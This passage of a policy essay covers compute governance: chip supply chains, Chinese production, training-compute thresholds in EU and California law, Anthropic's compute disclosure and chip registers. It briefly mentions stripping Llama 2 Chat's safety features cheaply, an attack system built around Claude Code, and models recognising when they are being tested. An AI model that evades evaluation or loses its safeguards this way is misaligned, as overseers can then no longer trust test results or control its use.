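Chips are easy to count, and manufacturers publish their speed, memory and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Talent has no comparable measure. Sastry and colleagues mention citation counts, which differ between fields and favour older researchers. Data can be counted in tokens, but the value of a given number of tokens depends on the quality of the text.

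Even outsiders can estimate how much compute whole companies use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five of the largest developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI also keeps separate databases of chip sales and chip owners.

Compute is quantifiable but not uniform. Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, by comparing peak speeds in an 8-bit format. Peak speed is a poor guide to memory and communication between chips, which both matter a great deal when a model is answering requests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Anyone who tracked only the first number would have missed much of the growth in what the chips could do. Measurements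 of compute are still far better than any available for algorithms or talent, but a regulator may need more than one unit.

Measuring chips also does not show what they are used for. People use the same chips to train frontier models, recommend films and help develop medicines, and it is physically possible to train a model by linking many gaming processors together. Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with uranium, concede that enriched uranium has a much narrower range of uses than a capable model.

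They reply that the relevant chips are at least easy to tell from the rest. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Frontier training is also too expensive for private individuals. They estimate that renting enough H100s for GPT-4's training run would have cost about $100 million in early 2024. A rule limited to large quantities of data-centre chips would not affect home computers or phones, but it would still cover many large companies whose work has nothing to do with frontier models.

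### Who makes the chips

Three steps in the supply chain matter most for control: designing the chip, manufacturing it, and making the lithography machines that print its circuits. Chip design has become more competitive, and the other two steps have hardly changed.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia-designed chips accounted for more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 and about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped. Nvidia's biggest customers are now also its competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all investing in chips for their own workloads. It cites forecasts that shipments of these custom chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for the processors that Nvidia and others sell on the open market. Google's TPU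 is the furthest along. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

A government that relied on Nvidia alone to track chips would therefore miss a growing share of them. It would do better to track chips through their manufacturer, because nearly all of these companies use TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of leading AI chips is close to 100%.

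TSMC depends on suppliers of its own. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

Newcomers cannot easily change this, because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The concentration makes tracking simpler, since a register could start with the output of very few factories. It also gives a few governments, above all those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, the power to withhold chips. Most countries lack this power, and some are more likely to have it used against them.

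### Chinese production

China is building its own supply chain. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of American export controls, made about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

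For now, China's output of AI chips is small. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production increases, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If memory sets the limit on output, Nvidia's overall lead in computing power would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

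Software is a further obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but adds that they can train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

How this affects the argument depends on who wants to govern compute and why. American restrictions will become less effective as Chinese production grows, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the restrictions strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply chain. The Chinese government, however, could track domestic chips as easily as anyone can track TSMC's. An international register would need China's participation or have to rely on outside estimates like the one for Horinger.

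### Three cases

The argument best fits a new frontier training run. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, in three months. At the speed Meta's chips reached, it would need about 320,000 H100s, which would draw about 400 megawatts, based on figures for Amazon's cluster. Newer chips would use less power. Suppliers, power companies and probably several governments would know if the company bought or rented that many chips. A government with authority over the site, the provider or the chip supplier could ask what the run was for, and could stop it.

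Suppose a small company downloads a model with 8 billion parameters and trains it on a billion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B, so that it picks up some of the larger model's skills. Developers call this distillation. Generating the text takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, and training the small model on it takes about 5×10^19. At the speed of Meta's training run, both steps would take about 600 H100-hours in total. Even if generating the text took ten times as long, the project would use less than a thousandth of the chip-hours that Meta used to train the larger model, and two ordinary servers could finish it in a couple of weeks. A rule aimed at large clusters would not cover it. The provider of a closed model could refuse to serve a customer who seems to be collecting its answers for training, but this restricts access to a service and has little to do with compute.

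Running a downloaded open-weight model takes far less compute than training it did. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B runs on 16 H100s, and much smaller models run on a laptop. Changing a model can also take little compute. In an experiment that Sastry and colleagues cite, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200. Serving such a model to many thousands of people would again take a large number of chips, so compute rules could reach a big commercial operator but not a single user with a private copy.

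Controlling compute therefore works in the first case, mostly fails in the second, and works in the third only on a large scale. Sastry and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to act early. If regulators wait until a model is in use, they may never find all the copies, especially if someone has stolen or published it. The harm may also depend little on how many people use the model, since one user could obtain a pathogen's design and pass it on. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to remain necessary, but think rules on development must come first for the most severe risks.

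The same problem limits their comparison between chips and uranium. In both cases, a scarce physical input goes through a long, expensive process that inspectors can watch. An AI chip is like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, since some steps have only one company, while each good controlled by the main nuclear export group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But chips give off no radiation that could reveal them at a border. And someone with a nuclear weapon design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone with a trained model can skip the training.

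### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could estimate capacity from public information, require companies to report large training runs, keep a register of chips, or monitor what kind of work large clusters do. Visibility could also calm a rivalry. In the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength put pressure on the United States to build more missiles. But Sastry and colleagues cite work that finds sharing information sometimes makes a race worse.

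Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments already give some researchers subsidised access, and could do the same for work on vaccines or defences against cyberattacks. Countries could also pool their chips in a joint project. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, in which a government or an alliance could buy a large reserve of compute and use it to adjust how much is available to everyone else, and so the pace of AI progress.

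Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A cloud company could cut off a customer who breaks the law. Manufacturers could build chips that connect at high speed only to a limited number of others, which would let a buyer run small jobs but not train a frontier model. No such chips existed when Heim and colleagues wrote. The most far-reaching idea is to require several parties to approve a risky training run with cryptographic keys, much as locks on nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use.

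Tracking interferes with companies less than any of the other measures, because a company that has to report its chips can still run whatever it likes on them. If the government misjudges the risk, it has collected some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could stop useful research. Tracking also has to come before most of the other measures, because a government cannot enforce a limit on something it does not measure.

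That makes it less of an intrusion on freedom of action, but not necessarily on privacy. Sastry and colleagues single out visibility and enforcement as the uses that are particularly risky when governments take them to extremes. The privacy risk depends largely on what is recorded. The number of chips in a building reveals little about anyone, but records of what customers run on them could expose trade secrets and personal data.

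### The authors' warnings and five principles

Besides privacy, they worry that a regulator collecting reports from every leading developer would hold an unusually good picture of the state of AI, which spies would want. Employees who moved between the regulator and the companies could take secrets with them. Burdens on access to computing could also slow an economy that depends on people being able to run software without asking permission.

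The more serious warning is that centralising control over large amounts of compute would attract companies that want to influence the regulator and officials who want to suppress opponents. A hacker might also learn to use a switch that lets a government turn off chips remotely. Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned". They also point out that several of the full paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and say it is healthy to suspect a bias towards the interests of AI developers.

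To keep the risks down, Sastry and colleagues propose five principles:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing that is not for AI.
2. Use methods and technologies that protect privacy. Ideally a regulator would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules.
3. Use compute controls only for harms that justify prevention in advance, such as catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. For most other harms, penalties after the event are enough.
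4. Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled technologies at least once a year.
5. Write safeguards into the law, including limits on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistleblowers and the right to go to court.

A government that follows the first principle chooses not to try to control small distilled models and private copies. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest that compute governance may affect when dangerous abilities spread, and to whom, more than whether they spread. In the meantime, they say, society should use its large, governable clusters to develop defences against what people will later be able to do with small clusters.

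### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put preparing for the spread of AI close to the centre of their argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, broadly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central".

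The essay announces a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and sets out its views. The lab sees AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but it expects the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. It holds that institutions provide stability during this period and need serious reform to keep doing so. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, took a related position. It counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word did not imply a small impact.

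Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They find this view among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI's improvement as the main way to keep people safe. The other camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what both overlook. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, rather than ignoring the trials or treating them as fixed.

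Their view applies most directly to proposals to slow AI down by limiting compute. If capable models will be widely available anyway, society has to prepare for distilled models and downloaded copies as the normal situation, and control over the largest training runs can at best delay it. An advocate of compute governance can answer that resilience may not be enough for the worst harms, because a society that can recover from a wave of fraud could perhaps not recover from an engineered pandemic. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a dangerous ability stays with a few large developers, and whether defences can be ready by the time it spreads.

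Neither side rejects the other's methods altogether. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They take seriously the possibility that AI is beginning to automate AI research, and want better evidence on it. They plan to get it by testing AI agents on long, open-ended research tasks. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. A government could complement such tests by collecting records of how much compute companies devote to research, without restricting anyone's access to chips.

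## Compute thresholds: deciding which training runs count

A compute threshold is a number that governments use to separate the largest AI projects, which they want to monitor, from small ones, which they want to leave alone. Developers whose training runs or clusters exceed the threshold have legal duties, such as reporting or testing, that others do not. The European Union and several American states now use compute thresholds. In late 2026, a dispute began in the United States over whether the usual American threshold was ten times too high.

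### Runs and clusters

A threshold can apply to a training run or to a cluster. For a run, the law sets an amount of calculation in FLOP, and the developer adds up the operations used to train the model. For a cluster, the law sets a speed in FLOP/s, and the duty falls on the cluster's operator, even if nobody has trained a large model on it yet.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first living example of a compute threshold. It used both kinds. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time such a cluster needs for such a run:

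10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

No cluster sustains its theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, roughly what Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, the run would take 29 days.

A much slower cluster can do the same run if it is given more time. Meta's 16,384 H100s had a peak speed of 1.6×10^19 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the order's cluster threshold, and could have reached 10^26 FLOP in just under six months. Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run that makes economic sense is 8.6 months, and about 11,000 H100s would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. To include every cluster that could do a 10^26 FLOP run within 8.6 months, the threshold would have to be about nine times lower than the order's.

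A threshold on a cluster's speed also depends on the number format. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, but only 51,000 at their 8-bit speed. Unless the rule specifies a format, the owner of 70,000 H100s could argue that the cluster is below the threshold. A threshold on a training run avoids this problem because the run takes the same number of operations in either format.

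### The numbers in law

| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Run above 10^26 FLOP, or cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Run above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to notify, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
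| California SB 1047 (2024) | Run above 10^26 FLOP that also cost over $100 million | Safety duties for the developer | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Run above 10^26 FLOP | Published safety plans and reports of critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1 (2026) | Run above 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessments before internal use and release, faster incident reports, and state-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Bill, introduced on 7 December 2026 |

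Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the one in SB 53. Grok 4, at an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, is above both.

Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a model could be dangerous even if it were trained with an amount of compute that is ordinary for a chatbot, so a single threshold for all models would be either too high for biology or far too low for everything else.

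In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it does not. The European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the same category.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count, since a developer could otherwise stop just below the threshold and continue training under another name. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total. SB 1047 instead set a second threshold for anyone who modified a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

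SB 53 has already influenced other states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Pistillo and colleagues cite a looser proposal, a 2024 draft law by Chinese legal scholars that would single out foundation models reaching a certain level of compute, parameters or use.

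California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the compute threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (2026), a reading of the bill by the blogger Mowshowitz. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies, Washenko reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

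### The case for a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It identifies which models to examine, and the examination then shows whether a model is dangerous.

Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate the total before training and an outsider can check it afterwards. Training at the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers.

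Heim and Koessler similarly conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the most suitable single measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight, but that a regulator shouldn't use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

Timing is the hardest of these advantages to replace. A government can test a model's abilities only once it exists and count its users only after release, but with compute, the government can know about a training run before it starts.

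Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake for a compute threshold than including a harmless one. Nobody may look at the missed model at all, whereas the harmless model's developer only does some unnecessary paperwork and perhaps some testing. A fairly low threshold is therefore sensible as long as the duties attached to it are light. As those duties get heavier, it matters more that compute is an imprecise measure of risk.

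### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds in their current form will probably not reduce risk.

Part of her evidence is that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at inference all raise a model's abilities while adding little to its training compute. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but not when it will be able to write a working cyberattack. If governments use thresholds anyway, she wants them to adjust the numbers as the field changes and to combine compute with other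 indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy, so much of the disagreement is about how imperfect it is. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate considerable error, but only if the most dangerous models usually fall above it. The link between compute and capability has been weak for years, as the comparisons of Chinchilla with Gopher and of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 show.

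### Better algorithms

Each year developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3×10^25 in a year. The compute needed would fall to a tenth of today's figure in 2.1 years, or between 1.3 and 3.3 years across Epoch AI's range of rates.

These rates may overstate what a small developer gains. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become more valuable as compute grows. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If much of recent progress is of this kind, a company that trains far below the threshold will catch up more slowly than the frontier's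 rate of improvement suggests. But this does little to keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP effective, because a developer just below it already trains at a scale where the improvements help.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, weakens the connection further. The EU AI Act's recitals partly account for this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total, but this barely changes the result. Qwen3-8B took about 1.7×10^24 FLOP to train. Having Llama 3.1 405B write a billion tokens for it would add 8×10^20 FLOP, or about 0.05%. The new model would still be at a sixth of the European threshold, even though it had learned from a model trained with almost four times the threshold.

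This sum excludes the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train Llama. It is hard to see how a law could include them, because many models have learned from text generated by other models, and their developers often don't know which models wrote it.

### Reasoning, tools and special data

A model's abilities can also grow after training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and argue that they weaken any policy based on a model's training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which such policies regulate, but their examples are easy to check.

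Within limits, a developer can make up for less training by letting the model reason longer, generating more text before it answers. By combining many attempts at a problem, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Training thresholds don't count any of this inference compute.

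Tools and surrounding software are another source of capability. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such systems cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy them once the design is public.

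Specialised data can matter even more. Goemans and colleagues cite research finding that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A government laboratory with secret data on pathogens might therefore get dangerous results from a model that seemed harmless in its developer's tests.

People can apply these gains to models above or below the threshold. The threshold can still separate the strongest models from the rest, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what someone can do with a model below it.

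### How many models are above the lines

Developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold as algorithms improve, but growing budgets still push more models over it. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many more notable models would pass that level.

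| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030. The conservative one assumes that investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. More models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Epoch AI had already identified over 30 of them by June 2025.

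The projection covers only models that companies announce and that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability. It also counts a pretrained model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, are counted once. A law that treated each released version separately would apply to many more models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

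Cheaper chips have a similar effect. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, then in about six years a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs now. A threshold that applies only to rich companies today will gradually cover others without any change in the law.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published details of its own training that bear directly on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN and Radar Digital attribute the same claim to Kaplan's article of that day. According to the passage backslashN quotes, many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

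The claim covers only most released models, which is narrower than some reactions suggest. Some released models may therefore have exceeded the line, and Anthropic did not say which. The claim also leaves out internal models, and Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model. The totals include reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether they also include the computing power used by other models to write training data.

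Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, thinks the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Outsiders' estimates can be far off, including his own. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit format, but after the disclosure he considered a figure about a quarter of that. A regulator who relied on his first estimate would have wrongly placed these models above the 10^26 threshold.

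SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan if it is large enough and has trained even one model above 10^26 operations. But developers must issue a report with a new model only if that model exceeds the threshold. If Anthropic's figures are right, this reporting requirement leaves out most of the models that Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, released in the law's first year.

Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's summary of his article, algorithmic progress now accounts for most gains in capability, and a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above 10^26 FLOP. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

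Anthropic has an interest in the figures it disclosed, because they support the 10^25 threshold it has requested since June 2026. No outsider has published the chip records that would confirm the figures. But a lower threshold would put more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so the company is less likely to have understated its compute to gain an advantage.

The forum post is more pessimistic about proposals for international agreements, some of which assume that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train such a model, a secret project would need about 11,000 H100s for nine months and about 14 megawatts of power. If 10^25 is enough, it would need about 1,100 chips and 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary buildings could supply. A legislature can lower a threshold with one amendment, but the smaller clusters it would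 then have to find are much easier to hide. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the conclusion depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody has established.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, four days before the disclosure and a week before legislators introduced AB 1. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold would be a hundred times too low, because leading models take about 10^27 FLOP. In his view, small companies and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for far more capable systems, which rich laboratories could more easily afford.

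Sacks's 10^27 and Anthropic's 10^26 can both be right if they refer to different models. *my picture of the present in ai* gives an outside estimate of about 10^27 for Claude Mythos. It starts from a 300-megawatt site, which could power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set of chips would have a peak speed of 4×10^20 FLOP/s in an 8-bit format, and running at 40% of that speed for three months gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP. This calculation shows only what a company could have done with such a site, not what Anthropic did.

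The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used half as much compute as Sacks's figure of 10^27. His figure is plausible if he meant the very largest models, but it is too high for leading models in general, since some that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that amount. Those models used less than ten times the compute of a 10^25 threshold.

His point about costs does not depend on the exact ratio. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million for computing alone. That is far beyond the budget of a hobbyist or a typical university group, but within reach of a well-funded start-up. Several well-known open models would still be exempt, including Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3×10^24.

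AB 1 partly addresses the objection by dividing developers into two groups. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest requirements apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Smaller developers above 10^25 would avoid the embedded evaluators but would still have other duties. The bill would require developers to report a critical incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and a company with thirty employees may struggle to keep someone on call for this. Sacks's objection is therefore weaker against AB 1 than against a law that places the same duties on every developer above the threshold.

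### Moving the line

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to change it, and Pistillo and colleagues want every threshold to come with a mechanism for doing so. In Europe, the Commission can amend the figure without a new act of parliament. In California, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

Even with regular reviews, a legislature has to decide what its threshold is for before it can tell whether the number is out of date. If the purpose is to monitor whoever has the largest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier, about fivefold a year on the long-term trend. To monitor everyone who can reach a certain dangerous ability, it should fall about threefold a year as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be 2.5×10^27 FLOP under the first policy and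 1.1×10^25 FLOP under the second, a difference of more than 200-fold.

### Testing the model instead

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of using training compute as a proxy. Testing would account for better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning, regardless of how much compute the training used. But it would come late, because a developer has to train the model before anyone can test it.

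Tests have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest for this awareness among the four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared. And testers have to guess which tools and how much reasoning time later users will give the model.

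Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, because developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it.

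The main problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that a model with a higher loss can be more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

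A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, and then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. It would have to sell a weaker product or cheat deliberately to look worse on a capability test. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards small models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

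A measure of training compute includes reinforcement learning if the law counts it, so in this respect compute is a better basis for a limit than loss. But a company can reduce its training compute through legitimate improvements in efficiency. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to test first, and capability tests are a better basis for the heavier duties.

### Counting the company instead of the run

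Another option is to regulate the developer as a whole, which Goemans and colleagues call entity governance and say should complement rules on individual models. California already does this in part through SB 53, which reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 1 would instead set the threshold at $100 million of research spending. Spending is probably the better measure, since a laboratory can train very capable models on investors' money long before it has many customers.

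The leading companies are far above any such threshold. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or more than $100 million a day. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, the three-month total would buy about 10^28 FLOP, enough for a hundred training runs of 10^26 FLOP. This comparison is rough, because much of the money pays for serving customers and prices vary. But a company can evidently keep each run below 10^26 FLOP while using far more compute overall.

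Spending thresholds have weaknesses too. At the same cost per operation, $100 million buys about 10^26 FLOP today. As chips get cheaper, it will buy about seven times as much in five years. A company could record its spending on frontier research under another heading, or divide it among subsidiaries if the law does not combine their spending. Like a threshold on training runs, a spending threshold would miss a small group that builds an unusually dangerous model for a narrow purpose.

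AB 1 combines the two approaches but keeps some of the weaknesses of each. It covers only companies that have trained a model above the compute line, then uses their spending to determine how strict their duties are. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take 10^25 by early 2029, and a rich laboratory could again produce leading models below the line. A law that applied to companies above either the compute or the spending threshold would still cover that laboratory.

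A threshold on a company's total compute would avoid the problem of changing prices, and the company could not escape it by splitting its work into smaller runs. The threshold could apply to the chips a company controls or to the FLOP it uses in a year. SB 27, another California bill from December 2026, would go further by limiting the share of compute that large developers devote to AI research. Either approach requires knowing how many chips the company owns and how many it rents, which a rule on training runs does not.

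## Registers of chips and clusters

A limit on a company's total compute works only if somebody knows how many chips the company has. One proposal is a chip register, a record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and who rents them. It would cover the chips and clusters that an owner has accumulated (the compute stock), but not what people run on them.

Chip stocks are worth tracking separately because a company needs months or years to buy a large number of chips and build a site for them, but can then start a training run at any time. At the speed that Meta's chips reached, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A regulator who relies on developers to announce their runs might get a few weeks' warning, whereas one with a register would know from the day of purchase that the owner could carry out such a run. The register would also help the regulator check how much training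 owners report. Those 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year, so if the owner reports much more than that, some of its chips are probably missing from the register.

Checking how chips are used also requires knowing which chips exist. Yonadav Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs, for example, needs a directory of chip owners, because a developer could otherwise submit only some of its chips to the checks and train on the rest.

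### One batch of chips, from factory to scrap

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Jones published a detailed design for a register. An international non-profit, which he named OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), would keep it. LessWrong's *Compute Governance*, an index of posts on the subject, also lists Deric Cheng's report from the previous month, which evaluates a policy of registering AI chips.

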